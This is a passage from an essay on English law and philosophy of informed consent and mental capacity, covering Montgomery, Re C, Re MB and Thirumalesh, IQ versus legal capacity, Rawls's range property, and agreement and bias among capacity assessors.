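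Cardozo required the patient's permission but not her understanding. LSU's *Defining Consent*, a page from an American law school, explains that consent historically meant only getting permission before starting treatment.

By the 1990s English judges were strongly defending patients' right to refuse treatment. In *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson said the right applied whether a patient's reasons were rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent. But judges had done less to ensure that patients were told what they needed to know before deciding. Under a 1985 House of Lords decision, a doctor who didn't mention a risk was usually safe from a negligence claim if a responsible body of other doctors wouldn't have mentioned it either.

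### What a doctor must tell a patient

That changed with the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have babies with wide shoulders, and there was a 9–10% risk that the shoulders would stick after the head had come out. Her obstetrician, Dr Dina McLellan, did not tell her this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size.

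McLellan thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small. She also said that if she warned women about such risks, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she did not think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he got too little oxygen for 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim because other doctors supported McLellan's decision not to warn her. The Supreme Court allowed her appeal. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed accepted that assessing a treatment's risks takes medical skill, but said that this skill cannot determine whether the patient should be told about them. A doctor must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks of the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be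 likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The second part of the definition protects patients with unusual concerns. The judges took it from an Australian case in which an operation on a patient already blind in one eye risked blinding the other. They also held that whether a risk is material does not depend on its percentage alone, but on how the injury would affect the particular patient's life and what she hopes to gain from the treatment.

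A doctor need not describe the risks to someone who makes clear that she does not want to hear them, or who needs urgent treatment and cannot decide. The doctor may also withhold information if hearing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to stop her from making a choice the doctor thinks is bad. The right to information does not include a right to treatment. Lady Hale, who agreed with Lords Kerr and Reed, noted that a patient cannot force a doctor to offer treatment the doctor considers futile.

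### How little a valid consent can rest on

Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology and had worked for a drug company, and her mother and sister were both GPs, but she agreed to a vaginal birth without knowing about its main danger. She sued for negligence, not assault. Lady Hale quoted a textbook that distinguishes the two because a patient may be told enough to consent to a procedure, but too little for her doctor to have taken proper care.

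A signature can be weak evidence of an informed decision. Miss MB, whose case reached the Court of Appeal in 1997, signed a consent form for a caesarean although she was terrified of needles. Her obstetrician had not discussed the anaesthetic with her, because he regarded that as the anaesthetist's job. In *Re T*, a woman signed a refusal of blood transfusions, possibly without knowing that she might need one to stay alive.

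These cases show that a degree and a signed form are poor evidence of understanding. Kerr and Reed warned doctors against "bombarding the patient with technical information" and then treating her signature as proof that they had explained it. The cases are individual ones that went wrong, so they cannot show how many patients agree to treatment they barely understand.

### Why leave the decision to the person who knows less?

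One reason to let patients decide is that doctors make mistakes. McLellan had decided to offer Montgomery a caesarean if she expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9 kilograms by assuming a birth at 38 weeks, although she had already planned to induce labour five days after that. She admitted that an estimate for the planned date would have been over 4 kilograms. She had also ignored the scan's 10% margin of error.

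This reason would be much weaker if the adviser were rarely wrong, but accuracy would not remove an adviser's values or interests. Lady Hale thought McLellan's opposition to caesareans looked less like a medical judgement than a belief that vaginal birth was morally preferable. Kerr and Reed pointed out that what doctors can offer also depends on budgets and hospital administration. A very accurate adviser could still steer patients towards the cheaper treatment, and patients might be less likely to notice if everything it told them was true.

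Another reason is that the patient knows what she wants from treatment. The case of C, the man with schizophrenia who refused an amputation, shows how much can depend on this. Fordham (1994), in *The Right to Choose*, reports that the surgeon first put C's chance of surviving without the amputation at no more than 15%. The operation carried a 15% risk of death, so his chance with it was about 85%, and he should have agreed to it if survival were all that mattered.

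Suppose that for C, life with two feet is worth 1, death is worth 0, and life with one foot is worth *v*. On average, amputation is worth 0.85 × *v* to him and keeping the leg is worth 0.15, so amputation is the better choice only if *v* is more than about 0.18. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one", which puts *v* below zero if he meant it. In that case, no improvement in the surgeon's figures could have made amputation the better choice for him.

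A better forecaster could correct the two percentages but would still need to learn *v* from C. This need gives C authority over *v* only while he is the best judge of it. An adviser who had followed thousands of amputees might judge *v* better than C if it is a prediction of how content he would be on one leg, but not if it expresses what kind of life he is willing to lead, because then it is not a prediction.

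The patient also has to live with the result. Kerr and Reed wanted the law to treat patients as adults who accept responsibility for risks to their own lives. The argument is partly about motive, since the person who will suffer from a mistake has the most reason to avoid it, though this matters less if the adviser rarely makes mistakes. It is also about fairness, and it still seems unfair to impose a risk on someone who has refused it, however accurate the estimate. But a five-year-old also has to live with the result of an operation, so the argument applies only to people who have capacity.

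The argument that patients own their bodies depends least on whether the adviser might be wrong. Cardozo called Schloendorff's operation a trespass, not merely negligence, and a trespass is wrong even if it benefits the owner. In *MS, R (on the application of) v Collins and Another* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a pregnant woman could refuse an invasion of her body even if her own life or her unborn child's depended on it. On that reasoning, being more certain that an operation would save her life does not justify performing it without her consent.

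However, this argument covers only interference with the body. It does not apply to someone who wants to make a foolish investment, or to a patient who wants a treatment that no doctor will offer. The philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by those who know better is a broader reply. He argues that superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone authority over other people.

### C and the test that included belief

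C was 68 and had spent almost 30 years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 staff found gangrene in his foot. When he refused amputation, the surgeon booked the operation anyway, hoping he would change his mind. Broadmoor staff briefly thought that two surgeons could authorise it by agreeing that he was unable to decide.

C did agree to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which ended the immediate danger. But the hospital would not promise never to amputate, so C asked the High Court to forbid it.

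An expert psychiatrist told Mr Justice Thorpe that deciding about treatment has three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. The psychiatrist thought C could take in what the doctors told him but did not really believe it. He could not tell whether C's doubt that he would die came from his illness, his ordinary convictions, or both.

Thorpe accepted the three stages and still found that C had capacity, writing that "in his own way he believes it". He seems to have stretched the word "believe" to avoid overruling a man who had made a clear choice. The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993) reported that Thorpe's order barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without C's written consent.

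C's own psychiatrist was sure that he lacked capacity, but nobody had told her that the danger had receded. Thorpe thought her mistaken belief that C was about to die had affected her assessment of his ability to decide.

### How a possible sign became a requirement

In *Re MB* (Court of Appeal, 1997), the patient believed her doctors. Miss MB was about 23, and her baby was lying feet first. Her doctors put the risk to the baby from a vaginal birth at 50%. She wanted a caesarean but could not face the needle. She agreed to breathe the anaesthetic through a mask instead, then pushed the mask away on the operating table.

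The judges heard her appeal at eleven at night and dismissed it about two hours later. They held that panic had temporarily left her unable to decide. The next morning she signed another form and cooperated fully, and her son was born healthy.

Lady Justice Butler-Sloss's test in *Re MB* no longer had a separate stage for belief. She said only that if a phobia or compulsive disorder "stifles belief in the information", the patient's decision "may not be a true one". Disbelief was therefore a possible sign that something had prevented the patient from deciding.

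Ten years later, in *Re MM*, Mr Justice Munby made belief a requirement for capacity rather than just evidence of it. The case concerned a woman with schizophrenia and a learning disability whose partner of 15 years had been violent to her. Munby reasoned that a person who does not believe information does not understand it and cannot use or weigh it. He decided the case just before the relevant parts of the MCA came into force, but thought the Act's test was essentially the same.

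Bartlett, in *Capacity, Best Interests and Sex*, objected that this reading of the Act was unconvincing. The Law Commission had considered the cases that required belief when it drafted its proposals, so Parliament had not left the word out by accident. He thought the test should turn on the reason for the disbelief. Someone who disbelieves her doctor because of a psychotic delusion may well lack capacity, but it would be "bizarre" to say the same of an experienced consultant who disagreed with a less experienced colleague about her own treatment. Bartlett also warned that a finding of disbelief could hide a breakdown of trust and put all the blame for it on the patient.

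Judges followed Munby nonetheless. 39 Essex Chambers' *Leicester City Council v MPZ* reports that a court applying the MCA in 2019 relied on his reasoning when assessing a woman's ability to decide about contact with other people.

### Sudiksha Thirumalesh

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had been studying for her A levels. According to the Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024), she was born with a rare, incurable mitochondrial disease that had damaged her sight, hearing, muscles, kidneys and lungs. In August 2022 she went into intensive care in Birmingham with pneumonia and Covid, and she never left hospital. She needed a ventilator, a feeding tube and dialysis every other day, but she was fully conscious and could speak through a voice box.

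By March 2023 Sudiksha's doctors were recommending palliative care and a limit on her dialysis. She wanted to stay alive long enough to try an experimental treatment in North America. "I want to die trying to live," she told a psychiatrist. She accepted that her disease was progressive and might one day kill her, but did not believe she had only days or weeks left. She blamed long Covid for the state of her lungs.

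One psychiatrist who saw her several times thought she had capacity. Another, whom she at first refused to meet, concluded from research on long stays in intensive care that she lacked it, but he changed his mind after meeting her. By the hearing in August 2023, only the hospital trust still argued that she lacked capacity, calling her disbelief a delusion.

Mrs Justice Roberts agreed with the trust that Sudiksha lacked capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity?* quotes the judge's reasoning at length. Following Munby, Roberts held that Sudiksha could not weigh palliative care against further treatment because she did not believe her doctors about how long she had to live. Roberts was satisfied that the doctors were right. She also thought Sudiksha had not considered that nobody had made a firm, funded offer of the experimental treatment.

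Roberts still had to find an impairment of the mind or brain, and neither psychiatrist had identified one. She inferred it from Sudiksha's year of painful treatment, the deaths of other patients around her, her fear of dying and her "complete inability to accept the medical reality". The Official Solicitor had objected that this was circular, because it used the same disbelief to prove both the inability to decide and its cause. Roberts replied that she was relying on everything Sudiksha had been through, but this only partly answers the objection, because the disbelief was still part of her evidence for the impairment.

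Sudiksha died on 12 September 2023, before any court had decided what treatment was in her best interests. Her parents appealed and won in July 2024.

### Why disbelief does not settle the matter

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* reproduces much of Lady Justice King's judgment. She held that the MCA contains no requirement of belief. Munby had misread the passage in *Re MB*, where Butler-Sloss had written "may". King thought "belief" was either redundant, if it meant the same as the words in the Act, or dangerous, because assessors might look for something Parliament had not required. A patient's disbelief was "relevant, but not determinative". By the end of the hearing, even the trust's barrister accepted this.

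King also held that Roberts had not given sufficient reasons for rejecting the experts' unanimous view that Sudiksha had capacity. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Sudiksha would have passed the functional test if Roberts had applied it correctly. It set aside the finding of incapacity, so the law presumed that she had capacity until her death. But the judgment gives assessors little help in recognising when disbelief does show incapacity.

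Bartlett's suggestion to ask why the patient disbelieves her doctors is the most useful guide. A woman who thinks her doctors are impostors will not change her mind whatever they show her. Sudiksha had a better reason to doubt her doctors, because she had outlived their expectations before.

Suppose a patient is 90% sure that her doctors are good forecasters, whose predictions of death come true nine times in ten, and 10% sure that they are poor ones, whose predictions come true half the time. She then survives two predicted deaths. Good forecasters would be wrong both times 1% of the time, and poor ones 25% of the time, so the probability that her doctors are good forecasters falls from 90% to about 26%. This calculation treats the two predictions as independent, which is doubtful when both concern one worsening illness, but it shows how someone who reasons well can stop believing her doctors.

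If the doctors' predictions came true 99 times in 100, few patients would have such grounds for doubt, and disbelief would more often have another cause. An assessor would still have to find out whether that cause was, for example, a delusion, hope, or a suspicion that an accurate adviser was not telling the patient everything.

In *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors*, Wilkinson, Moore and Wellesley think that Sudiksha's doctors were right about her illness but that the decision was still hers. They distinguish a patient who cannot believe something from one who could but chooses not to. A vaccine sceptic may reject what every health professional tells him and still be able to refuse a vaccine. They also argue that values such as hope affect what people believe and are no reason to overrule a patient.

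Their distinction is hard to apply, because people rarely choose their beliefs. Sudiksha probably could not have chosen to believe that she was about to die. It may be more useful to ask whether any evidence would change the patient's mind and, as with the woman who refused dialysis, what she would want if the doctors were right. Sudiksha's wish to "die trying to live" suggests that she would have wanted the same treatment anyway.

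### Insight into one's own impairment

A patient may also disbelieve what the experts say about her own mind, which clinicians call a lack of insight. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* describes the 2025 decision about CT, the man with a head injury who had lived on the street, as in many ways the companion to Sudiksha's case. Theis rejected the requirement that CT weigh the effect of his own impairments, finding it circular.

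She also thought the first judge had overlooked evidence that CT understood his condition fairly well. That judge had cited a doctor's view that CT had no insight into his increasing frailty. But when an assessor asked CT about going back to the street, he replied, "I can't do anything without help."

Theis held that insight is a clinical concept and not part of the legal test. Someone who lacks insight into their general condition may still be able to make a particular decision. An assessor who thinks a lack of insight is relevant must record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's ability to, for example, weigh the relevant information. The charity Mind had pointed out that a person may lack insight because of poor schooling, limited English or unfamiliarity with medicine. It warned that otherwise agreement with the professionals could in effect become a requirement for capacity.

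An assessor who commented on the Mental Capacity Law and Policy article pointed out that some people need care because of their impairment, so it is hard to discuss the care without discussing the impairment. The best approach is probably to ask about consequences instead of the diagnosis. The 83-year-old widow may insist that her doctor is wrong to say she has Alzheimer's disease. She can still have capacity to decide where to live if she accepts that she sometimes forgets to turn off the gas and understands what could happen if she forgets again.

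## Why measured intelligence does not settle legal capacity

The widow's doctor could also give her a short screening test of memory and attention, scored out of 30, or a longer intelligence test, which gives an intelligence quotient (IQ). Neither test includes questions about the stairs, though either score looks more objective than a social worker's account of a conversation about them.

### What an intelligence test measures

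An intelligence test is a series of tasks, such as defining words, completing patterns, repeating numbers backwards and matching symbols against the clock. Psychologists compare a person's results with those of other people her age, and scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores below 70. A score below about 70, together with difficulty in managing everyday life, is the usual evidence for an intellectual disability, which British professionals call a learning disability.

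An IQ score is a ranking, so if every adult became much better at the test's tasks, psychologists would rescale it and one person in 44 would again score below 70. Every adult could pass the MCA's test for a given decision, because it does not rank people against each other.

The score also combines results from many tasks, none of which is the decision in question. It cannot show whether anyone has told the widow that a carer could visit twice a day, or whether she remembers her last fall. Tony, the deaf man who had looked at illegal images, scored too high for a diagnosis of learning disability, yet everyone in court eventually agreed that he lacked capacity. PC had a mild learning disability, but the Court of Appeal left her free to live with her dangerous husband.

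An assessor can still use test results. If someone has a poor memory for words, the assessor should keep explanations short and perhaps use pictures. A low score may also help to show that an impairment is why someone cannot decide, but only after the assessor has found that the person cannot.

### From the label to the decision

Older law gave low intelligence a larger role. The Mental Health Act 1959 defined "severe subnormality" partly by low intelligence and partly by inability to live independently or guard against serious exploitation. The guardian of an adult in this category had the powers of a father over a child under 14. This was the status approach, because nobody had to ask which decisions the adult could make for herself.

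*Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. (The title uses a term that many people now find offensive.) The article argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without removing protection they need. Under limited guardianship, a court might give a guardian control of a woman's inheritance but leave her to choose her job, her friends and her flat.

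Under section 2(3) of the MCA, a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions cannot establish incapacity on its own. A learning disability is a condition, although the subsection does not mention intelligence. An assessor who writes "IQ of 62, so cannot decide about the operation" has relied on the condition alone. The score may be a reason to assess the patient, but the assessor still has to explain the operation and find out what she understands.

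Northern Ireland's 2016 Act is stricter than the English subsection, which forbids only one kind of shortcut. Under *Part 1 Principles*, whether a person can decide depends "solely" on whether she can do the things listed in the Act's functional test.

The label of intellectual disability can still affect how people judge someone's capacity when they know nothing else about that person. *Barriers and Facilitators to Participation in Psychosocial Research for Adults*, a review of research involving adults with intellectual disabilities, describes an American survey in which 260 researchers and ethics board members read about invented studies and judged whether the participants could consent. Respondents thought capacity was lower when the participants had intellectual disabilities, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for respondents' attitudes to including such people in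 research. *Opening the door to university health research* recommends that researchers ignore IQ and ask each person about the purpose, risks and voluntary nature of the particular study.

### Comparing test scores with capacity

The best-known research on capacity to consent to treatment comes from the MacArthur studies in the United States. In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) gave three tests of decision-making ability to patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia, major depression or heart disease, and to three groups of healthy people matched to the patients by age, gender, race and social position. The patients with schizophrenia or depression understood information about treatment less well, and those with schizophrenia had greater problems. But only a minority of people in any group had significant impairments.

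Later studies found similar differences between groups. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* reports one review's comparisons of people with schizophrenia and people without a psychiatric illness on the MacArthur scales. Hospital inpatients typically scored 1.17 standard deviations lower, and stable outpatients 0.53 lower. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, these gaps leave a good deal of overlap:

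| | Typical gap in standard deviations | Patients who score above the average comparison person | Chance that a random patient outscores a random comparison person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatients | 1.17 | 12% | 20% |
| Stable outpatients | 0.53 | 30% | 35% |

Even in the group with the larger gap, the patient would have the higher score one time in five. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, so the percentages are approximate. The percentages also describe how people rank on a scale, and many people in both groups may understand enough to decide.

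These comparisons are between diagnoses, but studies that measure thinking skills directly do find a connection with capacity. *Competence to Consent to Research Among Long-Stay Inpatients With Chronic Schizophrenia* compared 27 inpatients with 24 people from the community, and found that capacity differed between the groups and was linked to cognitive functioning. The samples were small, but memory and reasoning probably do affect how well a person understands a consent form.

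Measured intelligence and capacity are too loosely connected for a score to replace an assessment. In *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*, clinicians judged that 17 of 52 patients lacked capacity to consent to research. On a 30-point screening test, those 17 averaged 28.1 and the other 35 averaged 29.1. Doctors often suspect dementia when someone scores below about 24, so nearly all of the 17 would have passed. The test is designed to detect much more serious problems, and a full intelligence test might have separated the groups better. The clinicians judged that all the patients with a university degree had capacity.

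Stronger evidence comes from assessing the same people's capacity to make two different decisions. In *Cross-sectional study on the dissociation of decision-making capacity for antipsychotic treatment*, 78% of patients with schizophrenia had reduced capacity to consent to antipsychotic drugs. About a third of those patients could consent to COVID-19 vaccination. Reduced capacity to decide about antipsychotics was associated with more severe psychotic symptoms and poor insight, while capacity to decide about vaccination was related to cognitive ability. A patient has only one IQ score, so a doctor cannot use it to determine that she can make one of these decisions but not the other.

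Research on intellectual disability also finds differences in ability. In *Decision-making regarding social situations in people with intellectual disability*, Fusinska-Korpik and Gacek (2024) compared 80 vocational students who had mild intellectual disabilities with 80 students of similar age from mainstream vocational schools. The students with intellectual disabilities scored lower on every story about an important life decision and at every stage of deciding, though the gap varied between stages. The task measured how well the students made decisions, not whether they could make them at all.

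*Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* cites a study in which most adults with intellectual disabilities could describe a research project's purpose, their part in it, and their right to refuse or withdraw. Another study found that people with mild disabilities had less difficulty understanding and reasoning about an imaginary trial than people with moderate ones. Severity therefore helps predict who will need more support, but many people with a low IQ can still decide whether to take part.

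One large American drug trial applied this distinction. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among individuals in the CATIE schizophrenia trial* reports that 1,447 participants took extensive cognitive tests and a separate assessment of their capacity to consent to research. Participants had to show adequate decision-making capacity before researchers could assign them to a treatment.

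### Newton and his neighbours

The evidence leaves open the moral question of whether competent adults who make better decisions should have more authority. Even a perfect test of decision-making ability would show only that some competent adults decide much better than others.

Thomas Jefferson rejected this kind of reasoning in a letter of 25 February 1809, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*. Grégoire, a French bishop who opposed slavery, had sent him a book about the literature of Black writers. Jefferson, who had earlier expressed doubts about Black people's natural intelligence, replied that he hoped to see those doubts refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property.

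Jefferson did not live by this argument, since he held hundreds of people in slavery. That October, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, he dismissed Grégoire's evidence as the product of credulity and called his own reply "a very soft answer". But the argument does not depend on his sincerity. If it is right, Black Americans were entitled to equal rights even if every insulting belief about their intelligence had been true, so nobody had to disprove those beliefs first.

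Jefferson did not explain why superior understanding gives no authority. A two-year-old understands less than Newton did, and few people would let her manage her own property. Anyone who agrees with Jefferson has to explain why differences in ability matter between an adult and a two-year-old but not between Newton and his neighbours.

### Rawls's range property

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) bases equal rights on two capacities. People must be able to form a conception of their own good, and they must have a sense of justice, meaning a desire to act fairly that normally affects what they do. People have these capacities to different degrees, but everyone who has them to a certain minimum is entitled to the same basic liberties.

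Rawls called this kind of feature a range property, and explained it with a circle. A point is inside the circle if *x*² + *y*² is less than 1. The point (0, 0) is at the centre and (0.6, 0.7) is near the edge, because 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, but both are inside. The point (0.8, 0.7) gives 1.13, so it is outside. Although the coordinates vary continuously, every point inside the circle is equally inside it.

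Rawls thought people resist this idea because they assume that rights exist to maximise something. If the aim is the greatest total satisfaction, a person's ability to produce or enjoy it may be a reason to give her more or fewer rights. Likewise, if the only purpose of letting people decide is to get good decisions, the best decision-maker has the strongest claim to make them, and the law should adopt a relative standard. Rawls's theory does not maximise anything in this way, so he could treat greater ability as a natural advantage that brings no additional basic rights.

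The MCA's threshold standard has the same structure, because everyone who passes the functional test for a decision has the full right to make it. But Rawls counted people who have the potential for the two capacities, including babies, whose parents exercise their rights for them. He would treat someone who had temporarily lost her abilities similarly, but he admitted that permanent loss was a difficulty he had not examined. A person can therefore be inside Rawls's range and still be unable to decide about an operation. His argument supports having a threshold, but an assessor cannot use it to decide where the threshold for a particular decision should be.

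### Carter's case for not looking inside

The philosopher Richard Arneson accepted that Rawls had chosen relevant abilities but thought Rawls had not explained why further differences in them should stop mattering. *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal* (Arneson, 1999) raises the same worry about Kantian theories, which give equal status to everyone capable of rational agency. Arneson compares them to a theory that gives first-class moral status to everyone over six feet tall. If being taller is better, such a theory must explain why someone seven feet tall should not rank above someone barely over six feet. *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* (Floris, 2023) calls this the variations objection.

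Ian Carter replies that to respect someone is to treat her as opaque, by attending to her outward conduct as an agent without looking inside to rank her abilities. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) argues that once people are above a minimum, respect requires others not to act on assessments of their basic abilities as agents. People above the minimum still differ in ability, but Carter holds that there are moral reasons to base a person's status on being above it and not on her exact position. Similarly, a nervous driver and a racing champion who both hold driving licences have the same right to use the road.

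Critics objected that a duty to ignore differences in people's abilities could rule out ordinary judgements, such as when a head teacher has to compare candidates for a job teaching mathematics. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, considers two ways to limit the duty. It might apply only to the state's dealings with citizens. Alternatively, it might require individuals to ignore differences in one another's basic abilities, and the state to ignore certain less basic differences as well.

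A capacity assessment examines a person's internal abilities, which Carter distrusts, but it is necessary if there is real doubt about whether the person reaches the minimum. His view gives the widow a reason to object if the social worker tests her without such doubt, or keeps testing her after she has passed. It also explains why the social worker should not care whether she passed easily or narrowly.

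Carter's argument may not persuade someone who already doubts that people are equals. That person could say that respect means giving each adult as much authority as her abilities deserve. Carter would have to defend his own account of respect against this one, and pointing out that everyone is within the range would not be enough.

A range property does not by itself rule out a second, higher threshold either. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) imagines genetically enhanced people whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. He suspects, like the philosopher Allen Buchanan, that merely having more of our abilities would not give them a higher moral status. But he thinks an entirely new ability might, if it were relevant to morality. McMahan was writing about when it is permissible to sacrifice one individual for others,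 so even a higher status would not automatically include a right to make other people's decisions.

### Why the range should begin where it does

Setting a minimum level of ability raises a separate problem. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the objection that, wherever the minimum lies, some slightly lower level of ability will not be enough, and nobody can explain why so small a difference should matter so much. Arneson had complained that Rawls did not even try to say where the minimum was. The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a similar question about people with mild intellectual disabilities.

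Rawls's defenders usually reply that the threshold is vague, but that this is harmless because most cases are clear. Nobody can say exactly when a man becomes tall, for example, but some men are plainly tall and others are plainly short. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* answers that the range of unclear cases has boundaries too, and that vagueness is harder to accept when a great deal depends on the result.

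Another reply is that gradual changes can produce sharp differences. Water gets colder and then freezes, and a student's marks rise one at a time until she passes. Physics explains why water freezes at 0°C, but no natural law fixes how much ability a person needs for moral status. An exam board can choose a pass mark, but the article warns that social conventions about moral status could preserve prejudice against disabled people. It concludes that any threshold is unavoidably arbitrary and that people just above and just below it should differ only moderately in status.

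Capacity law can justify a minimum more easily than a theory of moral status can, because a person must have some understanding of a decision to make it. A man who signs a surgical consent form thinking it is a raffle entry has not chosen surgery, so operating on him would not respect his choice. The functional test tries to identify people who remain in this position after someone has helped them to understand. This reasoning shows roughly where the minimum belongs, but not exactly how much a patient must understand about an operation before her signature counts as a choice.

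The exact threshold between capacity and incapacity also matters less because the law limits a finding of incapacity to the decision in question and presumes capacity when the evidence is evenly balanced. Critics who want universal legal capacity would remove the threshold.

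## Bias and disagreement among those who assess capacity

Outside court, a nurse, doctor, carer or social worker usually judges whether a person meets the legal threshold for capacity. The assessor may already have a plan for the person and need her agreement to carry it out.

### The assessor who also decides

Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows the same professional to assess a person, decide for her and then act. Suppose the 83-year-old widow goes into hospital with a chest infection and refuses to have antibiotics through a drip. Her doctor may give them anyway if he first takes reasonable steps to establish whether she lacks capacity to decide about them, and then reasonably believes that she does and that the drip is in her best interests. He has the same protection from liability as if she had had capacity and consented. (If he needs to restrain her, the Act adds further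 conditions.)

Section 5 protects the doctor even if he is wrong, as long as his belief was reasonable. Guidance from the BMA, the British doctors' association, likewise makes the decision-maker's own reasonable belief a condition of lawful treatment. Hospitals could hardly work otherwise, because staff make small decisions all day for patients who are delirious or unconscious.

A doctor who thinks a patient needs antibiotics can give them against her will only if he finds that she lacks capacity. This can affect his judgment even if he is honest. He may mistake a hesitant answer for confusion, or expect a fuller explanation from her than he would from a patient who agreed. If she agrees to treatment, finding that she lacks capacity only makes more work for him, because he then has to consider her best interests. He therefore has a motive to doubt her capacity only when she refuses.

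### How often assessors agree

Researchers can test how far a finding depends on the assessor by asking several assessors to judge the same patients. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Two assessors who each picked nine patients in ten at random and called them capable, without meeting anyone, would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

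κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if assessors always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, studied 55 people newly admitted to a London psychiatric hospital. Two interviewers saw each patient between one and seven days apart. They used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a semi-structured interview, alongside an ordinary clinical one, and then judged whether the patient could decide about treatment. Their totals imply these results:

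| | Interviewer B: lacks capacity | Interviewer B: has capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer A: lacks capacity | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Interviewer A: has capacity | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 55 |

The interviewers agreed on 50 of the 55 patients (90.9%). By chance, both would have found incapacity in 19.8% of patients (24/55 × 25/55) and capacity in 30.7% (31/55 × 30/55), for a total of 50.6% when calculated from unrounded figures. Kappa is therefore (0.909 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.82. This is high, although fewer than half of the 127 patients the researchers approached completed both interviews.

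Doctors agreed much less about people like the widow. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) showed five doctors experienced in assessing dementia patients videotapes of 45 older people answering standard questions about consent to treatment. Sixteen of the people were healthy and 29 had mild Alzheimer's disease, but the doctors did not know this. Agreement was 98% for the healthy group and 56% for the patients. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, not significantly different from zero. If these five doctors worked on the widow's ward, her right to refuse the drip could depend on which of them assessed her.

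Both studies used a standard interview, so the interview alone cannot explain the difference. The results probably differ partly because many people with mild Alzheimer's disease are close to the threshold for capacity, where a slightly stricter assessor reaches a different answer.

Most of the disagreements in the London study also came from differences in how strict the raters were. Some raters thought a patient could reason if she gave some sensible answers that roughly fitted her final choice, while others failed anyone who contradicted herself on more than a trivial point. Some accepted brief insight into the illness, while others required it to last. Lord Stephens's comparison with ordinary adults supports the lenient raters, since ordinary people contradict themselves too.

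Cairns and colleagues also asked four senior clinicians to judge the patients from transcripts. When the clinicians had only the transcripts, their mean kappa with the interviewer was 0.60. For a second set of interviews, they also had short summaries of each patient's history, reason for admission and risk of harm, and kappa rose to 0.84. The summaries may have helped them make sense of odd answers, and the clinicians also had some practice by then. But knowing that a patient was dangerous could have pushed them all towards the same verdict. Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so assessors who share a prejudice will score well.

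### Incapacity that doctors missed

Raymont, Bingley and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors*, looked for patients whose incapacity nobody had noticed. They started with 302 people admitted consecutively to acute medical wards. Of these, 72 were unconscious, severely impaired or unable to express a choice, and another 71 refused to take part or could not speak English. The researchers interviewed the other 159 and judged that 50 lacked capacity. The patients' medical teams had recognised incapacity in only 12 of those 50.

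According to Science News' *Medical Decisions in Question*, the teams did not wrongly label as incapable any of the 109 patients whom the researchers considered capable. In the invented example, by contrast, half of an assessor's findings of incapacity were wrong. But the researchers' judgement was also fallible. They too used the MacCAT-T, which Cairns and colleagues thought might have tested memory in some patients, so some of the 38 patients the teams missed may have been able to decide with more help.

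Matthew Hotopf, one of the researchers, was most troubled that patients who lacked capacity tended to trust doctors who had not noticed their difficulties. Doctors have little reason to assess a trusting patient who agrees to everything.

### How a refusal affects the assessment

A patient who refuses care is more likely to have their capacity questioned than one who accepts it. In *Improving Capacity Assessments for Treatment Refusal in Psychiatry*, Fundira, Jalloh and Krishnan (2026) treat a refusal of recommended investigations as creating a duty for clinicians to assess capacity and record the result. A model for clinicians published by MDedge sets a lenient threshold for capacity if a patient accepts a treatment whose benefits far outweigh its risks, and a stringent one if the same patient refuses it.

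The House of Lords committee heard in 2014 that, in healthcare, refusals often prompted assessments. It is less clear how much more often refusals prompt assessments than acceptances do. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* did not establish whether patients who refused were more likely to be assessed.

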